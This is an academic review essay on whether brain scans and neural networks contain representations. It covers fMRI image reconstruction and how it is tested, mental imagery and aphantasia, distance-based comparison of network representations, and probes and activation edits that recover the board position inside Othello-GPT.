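### Responses and harder tests

Brain-Diffuser had never involved selecting the best picture. Takagi and Nishimoto changed their procedure in a later report, generating five pictures and choosing three at random. Beliy and colleagues accept that leading systems produce pleasing pictures that are often unfaithful, and they blame the generators' ability to make realistic images with little guidance from the brain. Their coarse layout is meant to provide that guidance. They still rely on the NSD, and *Neurons++* keeps the same 1,000 test photographs so that its results are comparable with earlier ones. That is a sensible reason, but reusing the photographs means that better scores don't resolve the objection about overlapping categories. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) also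 uses Deeprecon.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain that a better test has to be one that genuine reconstructions pass much more often than spurious ones. To use illustrative figures, if 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 per cent of spurious ones, a realistic appearance multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06. Picking the true photograph out of 100 similar ones is a stronger test. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, a success multiplies the odds by 90. The candidates have to be hard to tell apart, and the scoring mustn't use the same features that the system optimised.

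In an improved test, human raters see two pictures from the same system, so that both benefit from its image generator. One is computed from the right scan and the other from a different pattern of brain activity, and the raters choose the better match. Zhang and colleagues compiled results in which Takagi and Nishimoto's method scored 50 per cent, which is chance, on pictures people had actually seen, while Brain-Diffuser scored 80 per cent. The test used only twelve pictures, but it suggests that the criticism applies much more strongly to Takagi and Nishimoto's method than to Brain-Diffuser.

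Even 80 per cent may mostly reflect the category, since the second scan usually belongs to a different kind of picture. Zhang and colleagues propose also running the system on a scan of another picture from the same category. Suppose reconstructions score 85 for similarity to the original picture when made from the right scan, 50 when made from an unrelated scan, and 80 when made from a scan of the same category. The right scan then scores 35 points more than the unrelated one, but 30 of those points reflect the category. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet validated the measure on independent data.

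Computers can reconstruct simple pictures from brain scans. In a 2008 study that Shirakawa and colleagues describe, Miyawaki and colleagues trained separate decoders for different parts of the visual field, using 400 random patterns of black and white squares in a 10 by 10 grid. The combined decoders could reconstruct patterns unlike any in the training set, including letters and crosses. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the system can't have been choosing among a few familiar kinds. With photographs, systems recover the kind of scene and often some of its layout, but current tests don't establish how much of the detail in the reconstructions comes from the brain.

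### Pictures that nobody showed

It is harder to score a reconstruction of something imagined, because the experimenter never sees the original. Kneeland and colleagues (2025), in *NSD-Imagery*, introduced a benchmark for which the eight NSD participants memorised simple shapes, complex scenes and concept words, and later recalled them in the scanner when a letter appeared. The systems had learned only from pictures that people saw. *MIRAGE* presents a system designed to carry over from seeing to imagining. Zhang and colleagues put the raters' results from the two projects together, in per cent:

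| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 81 | 74 | 88 | 83 |
| MindEye1 | 79 | 71 | 89 | 82 |
| MindEye2 | 76 | 50 | 91 | 65 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72 | 68 | 88 | 83 |
| iCNN | 76 | 67 | 73 | 70 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49 | 57 | 50 | 48 |

MindEye2 was the best system at reconstructing scenes that people saw, but four others did better on scenes that people imagined. Kneeland and colleagues found that simple linear decoders carry over better to imagined scenes, while complex ones fit the training data on seen pictures too closely. Most of the systems did clearly better than chance on imagined scenes, so the scans contain some information about what people were recalling.

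The scores measure how closely the reconstruction matches the picture the person memorised, which may differ from what they imagined. Someone who memorised a giraffe facing left might imagine it facing right, and a perfect reconstruction of the imagined giraffe would then score lower. In every study Zhang and colleagues found that used this kind of image-based scoring, people recalled a picture they had learned. Nobody has yet used such scoring to test whether a system can reconstruct a scene that someone makes up.

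The choice of measure also affects the results here. Koide-Majima and colleagues reported identifying imagined natural pictures with 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.4 per cent for iCNN. In a reanalysis, Shirakawa and others found that the newer method had no discernible advantage over iCNN in a fair comparison. They also showed that decoded CLIP features alone could produce scores of about 75 per cent when the scoring also used CLIP features. The same pictures scored close to chance by pixel correlation. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who cite this reanalysis, disclose that they took part in it and that it has not yet passed peer review.

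### Whether visual cortex works as a picture

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that imagining something recreates a pattern of activity in early visual cortex, and that this pattern works as a picture. The layout of early visual cortex follows that of the visual field. Someone who wants to know the shape of a German shepherd's ears can generate the image and inspect it, even if they never stored the answer as a fact. In a 1978 experiment, people who had memorised a map of an island took longer to shift their attention between landmarks that were further apart, as if they were scanning a real map.

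Zenon Pylyshyn objected that people know it takes longer to travel further, and may reproduce that delay when asked to imagine scanning. He also argued that a picture-like layout in the cortex doesn't show that anything uses it as a picture. If people could inspect a mental image as they inspect a drawing, they should be able to discover new things in it. In 1985, Chambers and Reisberg asked people to memorise the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. None of them could find the second animal in their mental image, though they could once they had drawn the image on paper. Later experimenters got some people to succeed by giving them hints, so the result is less decisive than it first appeared.

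Brain scans have since provided evidence about the layout. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Naselaris and colleagues fitted a model of local visual features to brain responses to seen pictures. The model could then use activity in early visual areas to identify which memorised artwork a person was recalling. Others have recovered the shapes of imagined letters using a map of how the visual field projects onto the cortex. The signal is coarser and weaker when people imagine than when they see, and another study found that classifiers for object categories worked in these areas only when both the training and test data came from seeing. But some of the spatial arrangement seems to return when people imagine.

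Reconstructed photographs add little to this. *Neurons++* receives its voxels as a flat list, without their positions in the brain. Reordering the voxels in the same way for training and testing would leave a linear regression's pictures unchanged. The regression would also work if the brain stored a coded description with no spatial layout, provided the regression could translate it. A successful regression also doesn't show that the information is in a usable format in the sense of Baker and colleagues, because its input is blood oxygen levels, while the rest of the brain receives impulses.

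Kamitani and Shirakawa go further, writing that "there is no image inside the brain", only visual information in another format. This seems too strong for early visual cortex when a person is looking at something. The cortical map enlarges the centre of the view and splits the view between the two hemispheres, but otherwise preserves the view's layout. Cells at later stages of visual processing combine signals from neighbouring parts of the map, so the brain uses the map's spatial relations, as Mallory's standard requires.

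Nobody has shown a similar use so directly for imagined pictures. In 1999, Kosslyn and colleagues found that applying magnetic pulses to people's early visual cortex made them worse at comparing sets of stripes from memory. This is evidence that the area contributes to the task, but the pulses disturb the whole area and would presumably also disrupt a description stored there. A better test would rearrange the activity during imagery, for example by moving the part that stands for one stripe, and check whether the person's judgement changes to match. Until someone can do this, Pylyshyn's objection stands for imagery, though the evidence for a picture-like layout is much better than when he first raised it.

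### Whether the person has an image in mind

People with aphantasia report that they can't voluntarily form mental images. Chang and colleagues, whose results Zhang and colleagues discuss, asked such people to try, and decoded the intended content from their primary visual cortex as well as in other people. So content in visual cortex doesn't guarantee a mental image, at least if we accept these reports.

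The two groups differed when the researchers tested whether a decoder trained on patterns from either seeing or imagining could decode the other kind. Its accuracy was 43.9 per cent in the comparison group and 26.2 per cent in people with aphantasia, which was not significantly above chance. Other studies have found that the two kinds of pattern overlap more when people report more vivid images. Overlap with seeing is therefore a better candidate for a sign of visual experience than decodability is, although a correlation with vividness doesn't show that the overlap produces the experience.

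Reconstruction systems depend on this overlap because they learn from seen pictures. They would probably fail for people with aphantasia, even where a classifier trained on those people's attempts to imagine would succeed. None of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of imagery scores relates its results to how vividly the participants could imagine. The sharpness of the output does not measure this vividness, since a generator can produce a detailed image from the scan of someone who reports seeing nothing in their mind, just as it did from shuffled scans.

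## Colour networks compared by the distances between their activations

A decoder trained on one person's brain scans usually doesn't work unchanged on another's, because the voxels in two brains don't correspond one to one. Likewise, the fifth unit in one artificial network has no special connection to the fifth unit in another, and the two networks may have different numbers of units. Anyone who claims that both networks represent red has to explain what the two have in common.

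### Content as a position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a state is its position in a space of activations, so that states close together are similar in content. Fodor and Lepore (1999) discuss his example of a space for faces in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Each face is a point, and each dimension stands for a visible property, such as nose width. Churchland drew three dimensions but thought people need at least twenty.

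In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the theory that a state's content is its position in activation space. They argued that two concepts can be close together only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties. To find out whether a dimension in your head and one in mine both stand for nose width, we would already need to know when two states share a content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. They called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again". Distance is also undefined between a vector of three numbers and a vector of five, so on this theory, networks with different numbers of units could never share a content.

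Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we only need distances within each network. If orange is closer to red than to blue in both networks, this is something they have in common, however many units each has. On this view, points in two networks represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points. The comparison has three steps:

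1. Show both networks the same *m* stimuli and record the activation vectors.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose network A has two units and responds to red, orange and blue with (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). Network B has three units and responds with (0, 2, 0), (1, 4, 2) and (3, 0, 6). The distances are:

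| Network A | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 5 | 4 | 0 |

| Network B | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Blue | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Each matrix contains the distances for three different pairs, so the lists to compare are (3, 5, 4) and (3, 7, 6). Their correlation is 0.96. If network B's vectors for orange and blue were swapped, its list would be (7, 3, 6) and the correlation would be −0.96. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or enlarging either set of points does not change the correlation.

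### Five colours and four input codes

Laakso and Cottrell used measurements of the light from 627 colour samples at different wavelengths. Their networks learned to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the sense organs of different species:

- **Real**: twelve measurements, each a number between 0 and 1.
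- **Binary**: the same measurements written as 96 zeros and ones.
- **Gaussian**: each measurement spread over five units as a bell-shaped bump.
- **Sequential**: only the sample's position in the list, as three digits. This contains some information about colour, because the list began with 115 reds, followed by 120 yellows, and so on.

They trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but with different random starting weights. The correlations between networks trained on the same code were all above 0.87. The correlations between networks trained on different codes were above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential code.

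Three of the codes had similar distances between inputs before any network processed them, which makes the result across codes less impressive. These distances had a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian codes, and of about 0.6 between the binary code and each of the other two. The sequential code is the harder test because its distances were almost unrelated to those in the other codes.

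A second experiment used the sequential code and all 61 of the original measurements, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. The remaining networks had an average correlation of 0.93 when they used the same code, whatever their size. The average correlation between networks with different codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains the low correlation, but they didn't test this. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the worry about different numbers of units, but much weaker evidence against the worry about different senses.

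The networks also had to give the same five labels. If two networks each gather their samples into five tight clusters, one per colour, both will have short distances within colours and long ones between them. Their distances will therefore correlate fairly well even if the networks represent colour differently in every other way. The hidden layers weren't copies of the inputs, though. In the second experiment, the average correlation between hidden and input distances was 0.23 for the measurements and 0.33 for the sequential code.

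### Neural distances and distances in meaning

Churchland took this work to settle the matter. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property such as hardness. Showing that two brains are in similar states doesn't show that the states have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had offered no argument for this further step.

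In their example, my concept of a rock is a position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You place rocks at the same position on those three, but you also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. It would be odd to say we have similar concepts of a rock just because we agree on the first three dimensions.

This is a problem for Churchland's suggestion of comparing two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is less vulnerable, because the extra dimension would change the distance between rocks and turtles and so lower the correlation. But their measure includes no principle for deciding how low the correlation can be before the concepts count as different.

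The objection that neural and semantic spaces are distinct is harder to answer. The distances 3, 4 and 5 could separate three colours, three musical chords or three towns, and a network that sorts chords might have the same distance matrix as one that sorts colours. Laakso and Cottrell could ignore this because they knew which sample had produced each vector. Their labels came from outside the networks and largely determined what the points were about.

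Similarity may also be the wrong relation for some contents. As Fodor and Lepore point out, being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make "Nixon is dead" true. Anne Jaap Jacobson argues in the Brains Blog's *Anxiety about the internal* that similarity doesn't provide conditions for being simply true or false. A commenter replied that it can provide conditions for being more or less accurate, as a detailed model aeroplane is more accurate than a toddler's toy when both are compared with a definite plane. That seems right for shades of colour, but we can't identify the target from distances alone.

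### Swapping hues

Even when everyone agrees that the points are colours, the distances may not determine which colour is which. A network might give red the vector (1, 0), yellow (0, 1), green (−1, 0) and blue (0, −1). Red and green are then 2 apart, as are yellow and blue, and every other pair is about 1.41 apart. If a second network swaps the vectors for red and green, its distance matrix is identical, so the two matrices have a correlation of 1. A reader with only the unlabelled distances can tell that the points form two opposite pairs, but eight ways of assigning the four colour names fit equally well. The T network had a similar ambiguity, since each state had the same energy whether the network stored a picture or its negative.

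The rest of the network can remove the ambiguity. If red light produces the activation (1, 0) in the first network and (−1, 0) in the second, and each network's later layers turn its activation into the label "red", then both networks represent red, but they use different vehicles.

Distances between activations can leave open which colour is which, and this matters more when they are used to describe subjective experience. Fleming and Shea (2024) discuss the claim that distances between patterns of neural activity can account for how similar experiences seem to the person having them. If so, distances could explain why orange looks more like red than like blue, but in a perfectly symmetric colour space they couldn't explain why red looks the way it does rather than the way green does.

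Human colour space probably isn't perfectly symmetric. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping them would change their distances from black and white. With enough irregularities like this, only one way of assigning the colour names would fit the distances. We would still need an argument that a colour's place among the others determines what seeing it is like. Laakso and Cottrell acknowledge that we may not be able to compare experiences.

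### Comparing brains with models

Neuroscientists comparing a brain with a computer model can't match voxels to units either. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini addressed this in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). As MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the method, researchers measure how much the response patterns differ for every pair of stimuli and enter the results in a matrix. They can then compare a brain area's matrix with a model's. The pattern for a chair needn't resemble a chair, as long as the patterns for a chair and a stool resemble each other in the way the chair and the stool do.

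Two systems can have similar matrices and still respond to different things. Suppose every animal photograph in an experiment has grass in the background and every vehicle photograph has a road. A system that responds to shapes and one that responds to backgrounds could then produce the same matrix. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanisms could explain why studies comparing primate vision with artificial networks contradict one another.

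Others question whether distances are the right thing to compare. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair misses the overall shape of a space. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose moving from geometry towards topology. A topological description would record that hues form a ring, but not the ring's size or roundness. This should make comparisons less sensitive to noise and individual differences between brains, but it also leaves more ways to swap hues without changing the structure being compared.

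### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable, even when they learn from different material, such as images and text. A researcher can test this by giving photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then comparing how the two models arrange the items.

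*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated vectors, by an amount that grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. This would hardly affect colour networks with at most ten hidden units and 627 samples, but large models have many more dimensions. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models require 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models is more likely to be high by chance.

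Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that each photograph was paired with the wrong caption, and recalculating the score. They counted a score as similarity only if it was above what the shuffled pairs typically produced. When the reported score was the highest across many layers, they also used the highest score across the same layers for the shuffled pairs.

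After this correction, the convergence on measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. To measure this agreement, one lists the *k* items closest to a given item in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), or 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. The models didn't agree on how far away the neighbours were. Both might place "cat" and "puppy" next to "kitten", but at quite different relative distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to interpret agreement about neighbours without agreement about the overall geometry.

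Laakso and Cottrell's criterion requires the same distances, so this evidence supports only a weaker version of it. Lists of neighbours also constrain content less than distances do, because one can stretch a space considerably without changing which points are next to each other. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the models had converged on the world itself, because they might have converged on the things people tend to photograph and write about.

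### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, provide some of the best evidence for a shared structure. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and different models give the same text unrelated vectors. Their method, vec2vec, translates one model's vectors into another's without ever seeing two vectors for the same text. For each pair of models, they took a million passages for one and a million different passages for the other, and trained a translator to meet three main requirements:

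- A second network shouldn't be able to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- The relations between pairs of vectors should survive translation.

They then translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the vector for the same passage. They tested 20 combinations of source and target model. Six of these give little evidence about the translation, because both models were built on BERT and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without it. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched, whereas translated ones matched 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

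The results were much more uneven for medical records, which the translators hadn't trained on. The rate fell to 8 per cent for one pair of models and 1 per cent for another, although some pairs still matched perfectly. The pair with 8 per cent had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between translated and correct vectors (1 means that they point the same way), so a high average similarity doesn't guarantee that one patient's record can be distinguished from another's. This pair still did better than guessing, with the correct vector ranked about 346th on average rather than about 4,096th.

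Vec2vec works without the labels that Laakso and Cottrell needed, so it improves on their answer to Fodor and Lepore. This is possible only because the cloud of text vectors is irregular. If the cloud were as symmetric as the four-colour square, a translator that swapped red and green would meet all three requirements. The result doesn't conflict with Gröger and colleagues' findings, since all but one of the main models here learned from text alone and the translator may bend the space. The result shows that the models organise texts similarly enough for their vectors to be matched, but it doesn't show whether the vectors are about the events in the texts or only about the wording.

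### The same skull from two networks

The colour networks had learned the same labels and, within each code, had similar hidden layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that behave alike but differ inside, so we can't infer that two systems are alike inside from their behaviour alone.

Each network that Kumar and colleagues compare produces one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it does, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel also gives a picture. One network produces a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from 15 variations. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture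 to output the same skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the usual training method. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetric patterns appear in early layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show a disordered patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the output. This difference affects what happens when a weight changes. Suppose an early unit computes e^(−*x*²), where *x* is the horizontal position. It gives 0.78 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so a later weight on this unit affects both sides of the skull equally. Varying single weights in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

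Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate pieces do work that one could do, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect each other. They say the disorder persists when they look along other axes of the activations or change the weights in random directions. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the order is there but spread across many units, as it would be if the vehicles of representation were directions in activation space. However, the evidence comes from a few small networks that each draw a single picture.

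Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same fault. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. Later models don't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues say the fault may still be there. That is possible, but if wrong answers count as evidence for the fault and right answers don't count against it, only evidence from inside the models can settle the question.

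Testing behaviour could never reveal the difference between the two skull networks, because their outputs already agree on every pixel. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. A similarity score could miss the difference too. The distances between pixels at the output are the same in both networks, so a study that included the output and reported only the best-matching layers would give them a perfect score.

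Kumar and colleagues say that the Picbreeder network knows the skull is symmetric. A safer claim is that the network uses one computation for both sides, since nothing in its task would make a belief about symmetry true or false. They think it does this because its ancestors produced symmetric shapes long before any produced a skull. The colour networks with the same code had all learned by the same method from the same samples, which may be why they turned out so alike. A language model and a person who both use the word "red" correctly learned it in far less similar ways, so their agreement is weak evidence that they represent the colour in the same way.

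## The board position inside a model trained on Othello games

Testing outputs could never tell the two skull networks apart, and language models raise the same problem. A model that continues a text correctly may keep track of the situation the text describes, or it may rely on a long list of correlations between words. This is hard to investigate with ordinary text, because nobody can write down everything the model would have to track. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello, where the situation is just the board position, which a short program can compute from the list of moves.

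### A model that receives only moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move has to enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc.

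Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It has eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The input doesn't include the rules, the board position or which squares are neighbours. They trained one copy on championship games and another on 20 million "synthetic" games of random legal moves.

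The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the copy trained on synthetic games and 5.17 per cent for the copy trained on championship games, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a model without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

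### Probes and their controls

To look for the position inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations. For each square, a linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

where *x* is the activation vector and *W* is a table of three rows of 512 weights. Each row produces one weighted sum, so *Wx* consists of three scores, for black, white and empty. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training adjusts *W* until the probabilities fit positions that the researchers already know, while Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer:

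*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong, at whichever layer it did best.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. An error rate of 1.7 per cent is about one wrong square per board.

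The column for the untrained network is a control, without which the other two would be hard to interpret. The moves determine the position, so any activation that preserves the moves preserves all the information about the position. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input a different activation vector, if it computes with exact numbers. An untrained network therefore carries as much information about the board as a trained one, as measured by mutual information. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the untrained network and play through the game itself, so its accuracy would reflect the probe's own computation. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe evidently couldn't do this, because it failed on the untrained network.

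Researchers have proposed other controls, such as correcting for how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate about these controls was never resolved. Harding argues that a probe should be no more powerful than the network's later layers, because it stands in for them, and they have to extract the information if the network is to use it. If those layers were linear, for example, the probe would have to be linear too.

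### Editing the position

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations until the nonlinear probe gave a different answer for one square, say black instead of white. Each step of the edit is

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired position and *α* sets the size of the step. The method resembles the one for computing pictures from a vision network, except that it changes activations and leaves the input alone. One edit at a single layer isn't enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and partly undo it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at each later layer.

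Suppose three squares in a row hold, in order, a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is, an opponent's disc, and no disc. The player can move to the empty square because this encloses the opponent's disc. If an edit changes the middle disc to the player's colour, the move becomes illegal unless it encloses the opponent's discs along another line.

The test cases included 1,000 edited positions that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, Li and colleagues counted errors by taking the network's top *N* predictions and adding the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. Errors averaged 0.12 for possible positions and 0.06 for impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Each illegal prediction counts twice because it displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means one illegal prediction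 in about 17 positions.

The impossible positions are especially good evidence because no training game contained them. The results also count against reading the edited state as just an instruction to make certain moves, much as the mice's place cells might have signalled "lick now" instead of a location. When one square changes, the moves that become legal depend on the other squares, and the network's predictions changed accordingly.

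The Othello model easily meets Harding's first criterion, information. Harding's test of use erases the information about one property, and it has to do so for every plausible stand-in for the later layers. Nobody can try them all, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. Li and colleagues replaced information instead of erasing it, which is at least as informative because the new board determines exactly which moves the model should predict. The model's predictions could hardly have matched the new board so well if the edit had also scrambled the information about the other squares.

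Li and colleagues' edits show how a state of the network can misrepresent the game. They change the represented board from the true position to a false one, and the network then predicts moves that are legal in the false position, some of which are illegal in the real game. This satisfies Harding's third criterion, which only requires that misrepresentation be possible. To look for an error that arises without an edit, researchers could apply Harding's test for "waltzes" to the championship network, since about one in twenty of its top predictions is illegal. In those cases, a probe might show one square with the wrong colour, and correcting that square might make the prediction legal.

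*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding a grid of two kinds of seeds, showing the current position, beside whoever has been calling out the moves. The comparison makes the finding seem more like a picture than it is, because anyone can see how the seeds are arranged, whereas a trained probe has to assign each part of the activation to a square. Li and colleagues did find that the probe's weights for neighbouring squares tend to lie near each other, roughly in the shape of a grid, but even the probe for the untrained network produced a jumbled version of the grid. No experiment here shows that the network uses these distances, as Mallory requires of a structural representation. On this evidence, the state is more like a list with an entry for each square than a picture of the board.

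### "Black" and "mine"

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. They trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. At the best layer, these labelled 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes trained to detect black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures and finds that the method works even on a one-layer network.

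A little algebra shows why the first probes failed. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black if *m* and *t* have the same sign. Suppose the activation contains *m* and *t*, and a linear probe computes the score *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

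- The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have scores that add up to 2*c*.
- The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also have scores that add up to 2*c*.

The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can compute ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*), which is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones. If the network stores the board in this way, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe computed each disc's colour itself by combining its owner with the turn.

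The new description made the edits simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of its "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These edits are better evidence than the paper's control for its probes. In that control, a linear probe on an untrained network got at most 37 per cent of squares right, although guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game gets 62 per cent. Because the probe did worse than guessing, its score is weak evidence of what a probe could read from the untrained network's activations. The "mine" and "yours" probes already scored 91 per cent at the first layer, so much of the task may be easy.

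### Rival contents

The edits alone can't settle whether the state is about which discs are "mine" rather than which are black, because edits based on black and white worked about as well. Once it is clear whose turn it is, the two descriptions also pick out exactly the same discs, so the state can't be correct under one and incorrect under the other in any position.

The frog's fly detector, the classic example of indeterminate content, is different in this respect. Nearly every small dark moving thing in a pond is food, so "food" and "small dark moving thing" fit the frog's history equally well. The frog also snaps at small dark pieces of moving cardboard, which fit only the second description, so we can't tell from the snap whether it has made a mistake.

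No board position can settle whether Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" or as "black", but researchers can examine how the network computes and uses the state. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that take information only from the moves of the player about to move, and others that take it only from the opponent's. One direction stands for "mine" on both players' turns, while "black" has to be worked out from the owner and the turn. The rules also treat the two colours alike, so a network can predict legal moves without information about which player is black. These are good reasons for preferring "mine", but they concern the form in which the network stores the information, and both descriptions are true of the same boards. A player who thinks "my disc" and one who thinks "the black disc" can likewise have the same disc in mind.

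Nanda and colleagues warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a model of physics in which one unit's value is the square of the distance between two objects. This represents distance nonlinearly, but the square may be the more natural quantity because Newton's law of gravity uses it. A deflationist about content could welcome the example, but it doesn't make the choice between the two quantities arbitrary, because which one later computations take as input is a fact about the network.

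Other readings of "mine" remain possible. Nanda and colleagues defined it by whether the move number is odd or even. In Othello, a player who has no legal move must pass. The same colour then moves twice, and the odd-even rule gives the wrong owner for every disc. Editing the activations in such games could show whether the network tracks the player about to move or only the alternation. Separating "the board" from "the pattern of permitted tokens" is harder. A program generated the synthetic games, so the activations cannot be about physical discs, and "the board" here can only mean the abstract position that determines which tokens may come next.

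### One board or many rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network as a two-step procedure, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by finding, for each position, the earliest layer from which their probes could decode every square correctly and the earliest layer from which the network's final step would already produce only legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and more often towards the end of the game. The pattern was similar when they counted only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

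Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict them. Yet edits to the model's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board to improve it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that produce the same outputs as a model from those that also match its intermediate steps. In the endgame, the two-step account seems to be only the first kind of explanation.

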